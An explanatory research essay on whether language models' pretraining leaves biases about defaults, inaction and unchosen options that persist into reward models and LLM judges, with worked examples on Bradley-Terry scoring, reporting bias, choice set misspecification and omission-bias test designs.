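# Pretraining priors about unchosen options in reward models

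## Reward models, judges and the options people do not take

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a possible reply and returns a number, which should be higher for replies people would prefer. Developers use these numbers to pick among candidate replies and to train chatbots by reinforcement learning, so a chatbot will tend to produce whatever its reward model scores highly. Many developers also use LLM judges, language models that compare or grade replies in words. Nearly all reward models and judges start out as language models trained on a very large amount of human text. People who write about decisions mostly record what someone did, and write less, often nothing, about what that person could have done instead. A language model may therefore acquire lopsided expectations about the options people do not take, and those expectations could still influence the model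 after a developer has adapted it to score advice.

Suppose a woman is halfway through a course of six infusions. The side effects are wearing her down, her doctor thinks finishing and stopping are about equally reasonable, and the remaining appointments will go ahead unless she cancels them. She asks a chatbot what to do. One reply advises her to stop and another advises her to let the course run. The replies are equally long, polite and well informed, but a reward model gives the first 0.5 and the second 1.5. What could explain the difference?

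The two scores alone do not show why the reward model favours continuing the infusions. It may have learned something about medicine, for instance that patients who finish a course do better on average. The people who labelled its training data may have liked replies that defer to a doctor's plan. Or the underlying language model may have been trained on thousands of accounts of patients continuing treatment and rather few of patients cancelling, and so learned to expect continuation. The preference is also ambiguous, because the higher-scoring reply favours both treatment and inaction (the infusions will continue by themselves). *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that separates the two. A language model might advise letting surgery proceed when it is already scheduled, yet advise against arranging the same surgery for the same patient when it is not, in which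 case its advice does not track the merits of surgery.

### From predicting text to scoring replies

In pretraining, a developer trains a network to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in long stretches of text. After each prediction, training adjusts the network's weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting base model's probabilities reflect what people usually write. If accounts of a treatment usually go on to describe the patient finishing it, the model will give that continuation a high probability. A prior here means a tendency, acquired before any training on preference data, to expect or favour some kinds of option. Learning to predict that patients finish their treatment doesn't by itself teach a base model that they should, so a claim that it favours finishing needs further argument.

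Base models are poor at answering questions, since a question in ordinary text may be followed by another question. Instruction tuning trains the base model further on requests paired with good answers. In an exercise from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a small base model at first rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed markers of who is speaking. After a few hundred training steps, it answers the same prompts concisely and stops. The loss function is the same as in pretraining, except that it excludes the prompt's tokens, and the book recommends a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower. Instruction tuning can introduce its own biases, for example if the people who write the example answers are cautious by habit.

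To make a reward model, a developer copies a language model, usually an instruction-tuned one, and replaces its last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, with one that outputs a single number. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, describes reward models built this way. The new layer starts with random weights, as *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) documents for a model that scores summaries, so its first scores are meaningless. The other layers start with the language model's weights. The developer then trains the network on pairs of replies in which someone has marked one reply as preferred. The summary-scoring model was trained on about 93,000 such comparisons.

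Recent practice is similar. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) started its reward model from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model from Alibaba, and trained it for one pass through the preference data because longer training did not help. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) started from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) studied ten high-ranking open reward models, all built on Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3 family. The choice has since widened a little. *One Bias After Another* (2026) includes three Skywork reward models, made by running the same training pipeline on Llama 3.1 and two sizes of Qwen3. Still, many reward models are built from the same few language models, and a prior in one of those could appear in every reward model built from it.

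The forum post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* argues that most of a reward model's features (its internal representations of concepts) come from pretraining, and that preference training changes them slightly or combines them in new ways. This makes it plausible that a pretraining prior survives preference training, but leaves open which features affect the score and in which direction.

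### What the score means

The usual training rule for reward models is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and was not designed with language in mind. It gives the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B as a function of the gap between their scores r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

In the infusion case the gap is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that the advice to let the treatment run would win about 73 comparisons in 100. Equal scores would give 0.5, and a gap of 3 would give about 0.95. Training adjusts the weights to reduce −log σ(r(preferred) − r(other)), averaged over the pairs. If a rater preferred the advice to let the treatment run, the loss on this pair is about 0.31. If she preferred the advice to stop, the loss is about 1.31, and the pair has a larger effect on the weight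 update.

The formula uses only the gap between the two scores. Adding 10 to both leaves the probability at 0.73 and the loss unchanged. Because raters compare replies to the same prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt wouldn't affect any training comparison either. A score of 1.5 is therefore uninformative by itself, and a leaning exists only as a difference between the scores of replies. For the same reason, comparing the gaps within each case is safer than comparing the raw score for "let it run" in this patient's case with the raw score for "leave it" in someone else's.

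Labels can bias a reward model in these gaps even without pretraining. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a Bradley–Terry reward model for a simulated self-driving car facing an unavoidable collision. The reward model did not use a language model. Its input was 45 numbers describing the traffic and the car's possible action, and it learned from people's pairwise judgements over 200 scenarios. The driving policy trained on its scores was supposed to minimise casualties, but it chose self-sacrifice in about half the scenarios. The researchers attributed this to raters who preferred inaction or self-sacrifice to steering the harm towards someone else, and performance improved substantially once they removed the human feedback.

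This is weak evidence about people, because only two raters supplied the preferences. It is even weaker evidence about inaction, because the paper groups inaction with self-sacrifice, although a driver may have to swerve to sacrifice himself. But it is a useful warning that if a reward model scores "let it run" above "stop", the raters' preferences may fully explain why.

### Judges that answer in words

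An LLM judge keeps the layer that predicts words. Its prompt contains judging instructions, a user's question and two replies, and the model generates a verdict. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reprints a well-known prompt of this kind from MT-Bench, an early benchmark for chat models. Under this prompt, the judge must give a short explanation, then a fixed code for a win by either reply or a tie. It must ignore the order and length of the replies and the names of the assistants. The prompt doesn't mention defaults or inaction, so it gives the judge no particular reason to check its verdict for bias involving either.

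Papers define these terms differently. *RightDiff* (2026) separates prompted judges, which get no training for the task, from scalar reward models and from generative reward models, which write out a judgement before committing to a preference. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), counts prompted judges as the most common type of generative reward model. "LLM judge" can reasonably cover any language model that gives its assessment in words, with or without extra training. The success of that training can depend on the starting model. *HelpSteer3-Preference* could not produce a good generative reward model from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which it had used for its scalar reward model, and switched to a related model that already reasoned before responding.

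A prior about unchosen options can affect scalar reward models and judges in different ways. A scalar reward model no longer outputs word probabilities, so the prior can affect the score only through the internal states that feed the new layer. A judge's verdict is generated from word probabilities, so if it contains the phrase "since the treatment is already under way", pretraining helped make that phrase likely. But a judge may also write out the case for stopping before it reaches a verdict, which a scalar reward model cannot do. It is not obvious which design would retain more of the prior.

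### Defaults, inaction and narrated alternatives

The infusion patient's choice set has two options, stopping and carrying on. The one she does not take is an unchosen option, even if nobody writes it down. It helps to distinguish three kinds of unchosen option.

The default is what happens if the chooser does not intervene. In "She cancelled her remaining infusions", the default was for the infusions to go ahead, and she departed from it. If she had kept the default, cancelling would have been the unchosen option, and quite possibly nobody would have written about it because there would have been no event to report.

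Inaction means leaving the default in place, whatever its outcome. In "He got up and turned off the gas under the smoking pan", the unchosen option is inaction. He could have stayed in his chair, though this is unstated.

A narrated alternative is an option that a text mentions but describes as not taken, as in "She thought about stopping after the second infusion but decided to see it through." A narrated alternative can also be an inaction, as in "He nearly left the pan alone."

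Defaults and inaction are the easiest to confuse. A default is a course of events, while inaction means the chooser does nothing to change it. Inaction leads to more treatment if the patient's appointments are already booked and to none if they are not. Lee and colleagues distinguish agent-level inaction, in which the agent does not act to change what would otherwise happen, from outcome-level inaction, in which the act under discussion, such as surgery, does not take place. Omission bias, a preference for inaction even when the default is reversed, concerns the agent level.

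Status quo bias, a preference for the current state of things, is closely related to omission bias. *CogBias* (2026) lists the two together, though it notes that psychologists have separated them by experiment, and says both could affect a language model's healthcare recommendations. The status quo can also differ from the default. If a prescription lapses on Friday unless the patient renews it, the status quo is taking the drug and the default is coming off it.

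### Unchosen options and rejected responses

In preference data, researchers call the reply that a rater preferred "chosen" and the other one "rejected". These labels are easy to confuse with taken and unchosen options, but they apply to texts, whereas an unchosen option is a course of action that somebody did not take. Any combination of the two is possible. If the patient finished her infusions and a rater later prefers the reply that advised stopping, the chosen response recommends the unchosen option. In another pair, both replies might advise her to stop and the rater might reject one for its brusque tone, in which case a reward model would learn about tone from the pair but not about whether stopping was better.

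A story can leave out an option that a person doesn't take, but a preference pair contains the rejected reply in full, and the Bradley–Terry loss uses both replies. The rater chooses from a small, explicit set, usually two replies, or four to nine in the InstructGPT work, where a full ranking yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. The labels are relevant to unchosen options only where the replies in a pair recommend different courses of action, so even a dataset with a million rejected responses may contain little evidence about them. The labels consistently favor one kind of action only if raters side with it more often than with the other.

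### The open question

A base model's prior about unchosen options would persist if it caused a difference in reward scores, say between advice to act and advice to leave things alone, and if that difference remained after preference fine-tuning, the training on marked pairs. As of early October 2026, no published study appears to have tested this directly in reward models, though there may be a very recent one. The evidence is mostly indirect. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that reward models differ by base model even when the preference data are the same, but the differences they measured concern words for values such as freedom and love. Lee and colleagues tested eight models for omission bias, but all were chat models answering yes or no, not scalar reward models. Mbrice and colleagues trained a reward model on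 human choices between action and inaction, but it had no pretraining and so could not have inherited a prior.

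## What written accounts leave out about defaults, inaction and alternatives

A base model can learn about unchosen options only from what people write, and people leave out most of what happens. Someone who takes a pill every morning for ten years may write about it once, on the day she forgets. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, use the term "reporting bias" for this mismatch between what happens and what people write about. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" was about 15 times as common as "was on time", and "won the race" was six times as common as "lost the race", though most races have more losers than winners. The United States had 83 plane crashes in 2006 and more than 100,000 motorcycle crashes, yet plane crashes were mentioned more than twice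 as often.

Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons why writers leave things out. Writers tend to follow the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, telling readers as much as they need and omitting what readers can work out. Writers also prefer interesting subjects. A default that runs its course, such as a patient going to all six of her booked infusions, is usually easy to infer and uninteresting.

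But this bias varies by genre, and people report even unsurprising things when they care about them. They are therefore more likely to write about a decision to continue a gruelling treatment than about a decision to keep a phone's factory ringtone. Gordon and Van Durme counted events and properties, not choices, so applying their result to defaults is an inference, though a fairly natural one.

### Can a language model fill the gaps?

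Defaults do leave traces in text. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break, and "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people usually sleep daily. Gordon and Van Durme recommend sentences like these, which report an unmet expectation, as a source of knowledge about what is normal. "She cancelled her remaining infusions" similarly implies that the infusions would have continued if she had done nothing.

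Early language models made poor use of such clues. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, gave five models everyday events, each with two candidate causes or effects, and counted whichever made the sentence more probable as the model's answer. They then added "yet, somehow, she did not" sentences to the ones the models scored. Accuracy fell for four of the five models, often because they gave too little weight to the "not". These were small models from 2018 and 2019, so the result is weak evidence of what a current base model can do.

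Shwartz and Choi also compared language models' scores for various actions with how often people do them in a lifetime. The models were more accurate than raw word counts for some frequent actions, such as blinking and eating, but less accurate overall, mainly because they exaggerated the frequency of rare events such as dying. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) reports similar exaggeration for the colours of objects. Scale seems to help with colours. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues asked much larger models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, for the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias.

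Colour may be an easy case. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) found that models separate possible events from impossible ones better than they separate likely events from unlikely ones. The paper suggests that this is because text contains almost no impossible events but too many unlikely ones. Finishing a course of treatment and abandoning it are both possible, so judging which is more usual is the harder kind of task for a model.

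Writers also often need a negation to describe inaction ("she didn't cancel"). In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied negation in the captions used to train models that handle both images and text. They estimate that about 0.1% of captions in LAION, a collection of some two billion scraped from the web, contain a genuine negation, meaning one that describes something absent from the picture. Someone captioning a photograph of a dog and a cat has no reason to mention that it contains no parrots. Training larger models on more captions barely improved their handling of negation. When the researchers asked caption writers for a negation, the share of captions containing a genuine one rose from 2% under standard instructions to 52% for the same 100 photographs.

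Storytellers have more reason than caption writers to say what somebody failed to do, so the 0.1% figure shouldn't be applied to pretraining text in general. The finding that the gap came from writers' habits is more useful, because it implies that collecting more text from writers with the same habits won't close the gap.

### Events that stories tell as not having happened

Written accounts describe some options that nobody takes. Literary theorists call this material the disnarrated, after Gerald Prince's essay *The Disnarrated* (1988). Dannenberg (2014) explains in *Gerald Prince and the Fascination of What Doesn’t Happen* that the disnarrated lies outside what "really" happens in a story but recurs in both simple and complex narratives. Prince lists expressions of impossibility and of unrealised possibility among its forms.

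Only some mentions of other possibilities count as narrated alternatives. "She thought about stopping after the second infusion" mentions an option the patient had, whereas "She wished she had never fallen ill" mentions something she could not have chosen. A language model that learned from both sentences would need to distinguish them to learn anything accurate about choice sets.

Writers are also selective about which rejected options they mention. Dannenberg uses Prince's comparison of "the cat sat on the mat" with "the cat sat on the dog's mat" to teach students that interesting narratives need conflict. If writers also prefer rejected options that create conflict, patients who nearly give up will appear in more stories than patients who never consider it, and close calls will seem more common than they are.

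Mentioning an option also hints at whether someone took it. After "she thought about stopping", a reader half expects the word "but". Pretraining also rewards a base model for learning this pattern. The pattern's strength would depend on how often people write "she thought about stopping, and did", and the concept of the disnarrated doesn't include data on that frequency.

### Which alternatives come to mind

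Psychology offers better evidence on which alternatives people think of. In *Norm Theory*, Kahneman and Miller (1986) propose that people judge an event by comparing it with alternatives that the event itself brings to mind, and find it abnormal when those alternatives come easily. They describe an experiment about a Mr Jones, who dies when a truck runs a red light and hits his car. In one version he had left work at the usual time but taken an unusual route home, and in the other he had taken his usual route but left early. Participants completed the family's thought, "If only...". Of the answers that mentioned the route or the time, over 80% changed the unusual feature back to the usual one.

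This suggests that the written record is lopsided. When a departure from routine goes badly, people readily think of the routine as what should have happened, but a departure comes to mind less easily when the routine itself goes badly. According to *The Psychology of Counterfactual Thinking* (2009), a review of the field, thoughts about what might have been typically follow negative or unusual events. A patient who cancels her infusions and relapses is therefore more likely to write about the infusions she missed than a patient who cancels and feels fine.

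Regret follows a similar pattern. Kahneman and Miller asked 138 people about two investors who each ended up $1,200 worse off than they might have been. Mr George had switched out of the better stock, while Mr Paul had considered switching into it but decided not to. When asked who felt more regret, 92% named Mr George. Their explanation is that people find it easier to imagine not doing something they did than doing something they didn't do.

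Regret depends on what is usual for a person as well as on whether he acted, so it does not always favour inaction. In another of their examples, two drivers are each robbed by a hitch-hiker they picked up. One driver almost never picks up hitch-hikers and the other often does. Both acted, but 88% of participants expected the first to feel more regret. *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018) reports a successful replication of this kind of effect in two preregistered studies with 684 participants. Norm theory also predicts that if a woman who always locks her door forgets to and comes home to find her television gone, she will think "if only I had locked it", which means the alternative she imagines is an action.

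Most of these experiments asked people to judge short invented cases. The study of Mr Jones is more relevant to written accounts because its participants wrote down the alternatives themselves, but they did so on request. It is still an assumption that people who write unprompted show the same pattern.

### Getting the choice set wrong

It is harder to infer what people want from what they do without knowing which alternatives they considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, examine this problem for robots that learn a person's goals from her behaviour. In their opening example, a shopper buys an expensive, flashy pack of peanuts because she hasn't noticed the cheaper, larger pack nearby. If the robot assumes she compared the two, it will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

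In the formal version, a person picks an option c from a choice set C. Let θ stand for a hypothesis about what she values and r_θ(c) for the reward that c brings under that hypothesis. She usually picks better options but sometimes errs, with a parameter β controlling how reliable she is:

P(c | θ, C) = exp(β r_θ(c)) / Σ exp(β r_θ(c′)), where the sum runs over every option c′ in C.

This version is for demonstrations, where each option is a course of action. For other feedback, such as corrections, the framework adds a function that translates the feedback into courses of action. The robot then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the observed choice under that hypothesis. With two options and β = 1, the choice formula matches the Bradley–Terry model used to train reward models.

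Choice set misspecification occurs when a person chooses from one set of options and the robot assumes a different set in its calculations. The options she did not choose enter the formula for the probability of her choice only through the sum in the denominator, so a wrong choice set introduces error through that sum.

A small example shows how much damage is possible. Suppose a shopper values a salad at 2, peanuts at 1 and going without at 0, and β is 1. The salad is sold out, so she buys peanuts about 73% of the time and otherwise nothing. A learning program treats the salad as available and compares the true hypothesis, that salad is worth 2 to her, with the false one that it is worth 0. Its calculation for one purchase of peanuts is:

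- if salad is worth 2: e¹ / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 2.718 / 11.107, or about 0.245;
- if salad is worth 0: e¹ / (e⁰ + e¹ + e⁰) = 2.718 / 4.718, or about 0.576.

Each purchase therefore favours the false hypothesis by a factor of 0.576/0.245, or about 2.35, and ten purchases favour it by about 5,200 to 1. The factor is also 2.35 each time she leaves with nothing, because the two hypotheses differ only in their denominators. The shopper's behaviour contains no information about how much she likes salad, but the program assigns a higher probability to her disliking it with every observation. With the true choice set, the salad drops out of the denominator, both hypotheses give 0.731, and the factor is 1.

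Freedman and colleagues classify such errors by whether the best option was available to the person and by how the choice set the robot assumes differs from the person's actual one. They simulated people and robots in four grid worlds containing lava and a goal, using 24 pairs of choice sets for each class of error. Regret here means the reward lost when the robot acts on what it inferred from the wrong set rather than from the right one.

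| Class | Best option open to the person? | Robot's assumed choice set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Leaves out some of her options | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Adds options she did not have | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Leaves out some and adds others | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Adds options she did not have | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Leaves out some and adds others | 2.059 |

There is no B1 because a robot that only leaves options out cannot include a best option that the person lacked. Median regret was zero in every class, so most errors did not change what the robot did. The mean for B3 was high because of a few disastrous errors, the worst with a regret of 24.7.

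The results for A1 and A2 mirror each other exactly, because swapping the person's set with the robot's turns one kind of error into the other and reverses the sign of the regret. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is zero if each pair of sets is as likely as its swapped version and the person would choose the same option from either set. This gives little reassurance about text, since writers' omissions are mostly in one direction.

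The salad example belongs to class B2. In class B3, the robot can infer the opposite of the truth. In one simulated case, the person could demonstrate only two poor routes and picked the one that crossed slightly less lava. The robot assumed she could also have chosen several shorter routes with less lava, but not the worse route she had rejected. Her route was the worst of those the robot considered, so it inferred that she wanted long routes with plenty of lava. When the robot also considered the rejected route, it still inferred that she liked long routes but correctly learned that she disliked lava.

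The salad example becomes a B3 case if the program also omits the shopper's option of leaving with nothing. Its assumed set then contains only salad and peanuts. Each purchase of peanuts favours the false hypothesis by a factor of e, about 2.72, so ten purchases favour it by about 22,000 to 1. A single visit on which she bought nothing would expose the mistake, because the program would observe a choice it had ruled out. Written accounts may never include such a visit, because a shopping trip without a purchase is hardly worth writing about.

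An option can also be missing because nobody thought of it. In a fifth grid world, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed she had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. That extra route alone produced a regret of 0.666.

These are toy environments with simulated people, and the choice sets were random except in the fifth grid world. A base model also differs from the learners in these environments because it predicts text and need not represent anybody's utilities. If a shop has sold out of salad, the model can correctly predict that shoppers there will buy peanuts. The error would arise only if the model expected the same in a shop that had salad, or gave salad a low value because people seldom buy it. Ordinary preference data carry less of this risk because they record the rater's whole choice set,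 so if the error gets into a reward model, it more likely comes from pretraining.

### What a base model might learn

Everything that follows is hypothesis, because none of the evidence above measures a base model's prior about unchosen options. That evidence concerns word counts, captions, simulated robots and judgements about invented cases. The same text could also lead a model to expect people to do one thing while treating another as the better course.

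The clearest prediction concerns options that people often lack. If texts rarely mention that a treatment was too expensive or that a clinic had no appointments, a model might learn to undervalue the treatment or the clinic, much as the program undervalued salad. The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that the model treats unavailable options as rejected ones.

It is unclear whether written accounts would bias a model towards defaults or against them. Texts mostly omit defaults that proceed without interruption, so the ones they mention have often been interrupted. A model might learn from this that a mentioned default is about to fail, or that people usually override it. But sentences about interrupted defaults also imply what normally happens, and norm theory suggests that people treat the usual course as the one to return to after an accident. A model that learned this would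 lean towards the default.

How a model treats a narrated alternative may depend heavily on when the alternative comes up. Characters often reject options they consider before deciding, so a model could learn to predict that they won't take them. Options that come up after a bad outcome would usually have turned out better. Kahneman and Miller report, for instance, that people asked to change the result of a card game by altering one card mostly strengthened the losing hand rather than weakening the winning one. So a model might learn to disfavour alternatives raised in deliberation and favour those raised in hindsight. If reward models score common words higher, an option that texts mention often might also score better for that reason alone.

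Inaction is the hardest case. Stories over-report action, and people also seem to supply it when a story leaves a gap. Kahneman and Miller describe participants who read that a driver narrowly avoided a head-on collision and had to say how. Most credited something the driver did, although the other driver could just as well have swerved. A model trained on such material would expect people to act. But people so often regret things they did that a model could also learn that leaving things alone is wiser. This would resemble the omission bias that researchers have tested for in chat models. A single story can reinforce both tendencies. For example, a story about a patient who cancels her infusions and relapses shows someone acting, but also suggests that she should have let the treatment continue.

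## What would count as a prior that persists

Suppose a base model has learned from stories of regret that it is usually wiser to leave things alone. A developer builds a reward model from it, and the reward model scores "let the infusions run" above "cancel them". It would be tempting to conclude that the prior survived preference fine-tuning, but that conclusion runs together four claims:

1. The base model has the prior.
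2. The reward model shows the same leaning.
3. The base model's prior caused the reward model's leaning.
4. More preference data would not remove it.

Each claim can hold without the next. A base model might have the prior while its reward model shows no leaning. Suppose that when the base model continues stories about patients, the patients leave things alone 80% of the time. The preference data include several thousand pairs in which raters preferred advice to intervene, and after training the reward model scores advice to intervene and advice to leave things alone equally.

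Suppose the raters preferred advice to leave things alone so consistently that a reward model built from any base model would have learned the same preference. A base model that already had this preference would then agree with its reward model, even though its prior made no difference to the scores. Agreement between a base model and its reward model is therefore only weak evidence that the reward model inherited the prior.

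A prior can also cause the leaning without being permanent. Its effect might be clear in a reward model trained on 10,000 preference pairs and negligible after 500,000. Christian and colleagues found that base-model differences over value words narrowed as they added preference pairs, but did not always disappear. Whether more data would help also depends on what the data covers. A thousand pairs about defaults might remove the leaning even if a million more pairs about tone would not.

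Persistence requires the base model to have caused the leaning, but it doesn't require the leaning to withstand any amount of further training.

### The injured deer

A model that seems to favour inaction may instead favour one outcome, such as treatment, and researchers have to rule this out before asking what caused the leaning. They can test for it with mirrored pairs of dilemmas, which keep the same two outcomes but switch which one happens if no one acts. Lee and colleagues built 218 such pairs for their OMIT benchmark by having a language model rewrite dilemmas from an older collection.

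In one of their scenarios, a driver has hit a deer, which is badly injured and suffering. A friend in the car knows how to euthanise it humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for instructions, and the question is whether to have the friend go ahead. In the second, the friend will euthanise the deer unless the driver objects, and the question is whether to stop the friend. Answering "no" leaves the default in place in both versions, but the deer keeps suffering in the first and dies quickly in the second.

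| Friend waiting: go ahead? | Friend about to act: stop? | Result for the deer | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Dies quickly both times | Consistent |
| No | Yes | Keeps suffering both times | Consistent |
| No | No | Suffers, then dies quickly when the default is reversed | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | Dies quickly, then suffers when the default is reversed | Action bias |

A single "no" could come from a view about the deer. Someone who wants to end its suffering will say "no" to stopping the friend, and someone who opposes killing it will say "no" to going ahead. A preference for one outcome cannot explain "no" to both questions, or "yes" to both, because in each case the two answers bring about opposite outcomes. Answering "yes" to both, however, favours intervening.

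Counting how often a model chooses inaction would not be enough. A model that always favours the same outcome answers "no" to exactly half the questions. A model that answers "no" to both questions in half the pairs and "yes" to both in the rest has the same rate, even though its advice depends entirely on the default.

Some philosophers reject the assumption behind this classification, that a consistent moral view ranks outcomes regardless of how they come about. Someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die might refuse to order the deer's death and also see no duty to stop the friend from causing it. Lee and colleagues say their measure does not imply that acting or not acting is morally better. "Bias" is best read here as the name of a pattern in the answers.

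A more practical problem is that "no" means inaction in both versions, so a tendency to say "no" would look like omission bias. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates this tendency with someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. The dilemma can be worded as "Do you leave the meeting to help?" or "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" The situation and the default are the same in both questions, so answering "no" to both is a contradiction. The article covers a preprint by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, which found this tendency in most of the language models it tested but not in people. A careful test of omission bias would therefore include questions where "yes" means inaction, such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?"

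### From answers to scores

A reward model scores replies rather than answering questions, so a researcher can give it each version of the deer scenario with two replies, one advising the driver to leave things alone and one advising the driver to intervene. The measure below and its numbers are invented for illustration.

Let v be the reward model's preference for the deer dying quickly over its continuing to suffer, and let δ be its preference for inaction whatever the outcome. If the two preferences simply add together, then:

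- friend about to act: score(leave) − score(intervene) = v + δ;
- friend waiting: score(leave) − score(intervene) = −v + δ.

The sign of v changes because leaving things alone now means the deer suffers. The average of the two gaps is δ, and half the difference between them is v. With v = 1.0 and δ = 0.4, the gaps are 1.4 and −0.6.

By the standard of the table above, this reward model is consistent. It prefers leaving things alone when the friend is about to act and intervening when the friend is waiting, so it favours euthanasia both times. But the default still affects its scores. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reply that leads to euthanasia would win about 80 comparisons in 100 when euthanasia is the default (σ(1.4)) and about 65 when it is not (σ(0.6)). The omission-bias pattern appears only if δ is larger than |v|. Yes-or-no answers therefore don't show a leaning towards inaction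 when it is weaker than the preference between outcomes, and they show it more often in close dilemmas. This would fit Lee and colleagues' finding of more omission bias in scenarios that divided their simulated philosophers.

*The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (2026) gives a similar formula for the probability of a moral choice, σ((θ ± m)/s), where m measures how far the framing of the question moves the answer and s controls how decisive the model is. The paper recommends asking each question under every combination of framings instead of once.

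Reward scores need the same care, because the wording of a reply can affect its score. Suppose the reply that advises doing nothing always begins with "No" and the other with "Yes", and the reward model adds 0.3 to any reply that begins with "No". The average gap would then be 0.7 instead of 0.4. If the researcher rewrites the replies so that the one advising doing nothing begins with "Yes" ("Yes, let your friend go ahead") and the other with "No", the average gap is 0.1. Averaging over both wordings gives the original 0.4.

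Replies can differ in wording in many ways besides beginning with "yes" or "no". In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter language models' moral judgements. They concluded that some earlier findings about such judgements do not hold up. A reward model that scores one reply at a time is given no option labels, but their result is still a good reason to use many scenarios and several paraphrases of each reply.

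### Comparing reward models

A δ of 0.4 could be large for one reward model and trivial for another. Taking gaps between scores removes any constant added to them, but it doesn't correct for how widely the scores spread. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model from a more general one with a scale parameter, which Bradley–Terry fixes at one. With the scale fixed, the spread of the scores must reflect how predictable the preferences are. A reward model should learn small gaps if raters often disagree, but long training can make the gaps very large if raters nearly always agree.

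Suppose reward model A has a δ of 0.4, and its scores for two ordinary replies typically differ by 2.0. Reward model B has a δ of 0.3 and a typical difference of 0.6. A has the larger δ, but dividing each δ by the typical difference gives 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B. The default therefore affects B more, and comparing the raw δ values would wrongly suggest A.

One solution is to divide each δ by the standard deviation of that reward model's gaps on a shared set of replies unrelated to defaults. Another is to find, for each reward model, the scale at which its gaps best predict people's actual choices. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an extra calibration step of this kind for uses that need reliable probabilities. The second method puts reward models and people on the same scale, but a scale that suits everyday chat may not suit dilemmas about injured deer, so it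 makes sense to report results under both methods.

Christian and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing ranks instead of scores. This works well when a reward model scores thousands of single words. With only two replies, ranks show which reply scored higher but not by how much, so they would miss the leaning in the deer example.

### Two base models and two datasets

To find out whether the base model caused a leaning, researchers need to change the base model and hold everything else fixed. A crossed design does this with, say, two base models and two preference datasets, building reward models for all four combinations with identical settings. It repeats each combination with several random seeds, which control chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. The results might look like this, with each δ rescaled and averaged over seeds:

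| | Preference dataset 1 | Preference dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model P | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Base model Q | 0.20 | 0.10 |

In these invented results, changing the base model changes δ by 0.30 with either dataset, and changing the dataset changes it by 0.10 with either base model. If δ typically varies by 0.05 from seed to seed, the base-model difference is hard to attribute to chance. If it varies by 0.30, three or four seeds would give only weak evidence that the base model matters.

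The two factors might also interact. If P and Q differed by 0.30 with the first dataset but not at all with the second, the second dataset might contain the kind of comparison that removes the prior. This would be useful to developers, who can change preference data far more easily than pretraining.

Christian and colleagues trained reward models from two starting models on two separate datasets, with identical settings. They fixed the random seeds so that others could reproduce their results, but this does not show how much the results vary by chance. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) applied a similar design to cognitive biases in instruction-tuned models, using three seeds per combination.

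Calling the row labels "base models" is also misleading, because the starting models are usually instruction-tuned, as Christian and colleagues' were. A difference between rows could therefore come from pretraining or from instruction tuning. Researchers could separate the two by adding two instruction datasets to the crossed design, which would make eight combinations, or 24 reward models with three seeds per combination. Christian and colleagues instead checked whether the pretrained models' word probabilities already showed the same difference, which takes less compute.

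Even a difference that comes from pretraining might not come from a prior about unchosen options, because P and Q may also differ in size, architecture and other ways. The evidence for such a prior would be stronger if researchers first measured it in each base model and used it to predict which reward model would favour inaction more. With only two base models, that prediction would have a 50% chance of being right by luck, so a convincing test would need several more.

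### A prior that every base model shares

Adding 0.30 to every number in the table above would leave the base-model difference at 0.30 and the dataset difference at 0.10, so the comparisons that identify causes in the crossed design would not change. The added 0.30 might come from a prior that both base models share, but it could equally come from habits common to both groups of raters or from instruction tuning. In the extreme case, where P and Q have identical priors that persist in full, the researchers would find no effect of the base model.

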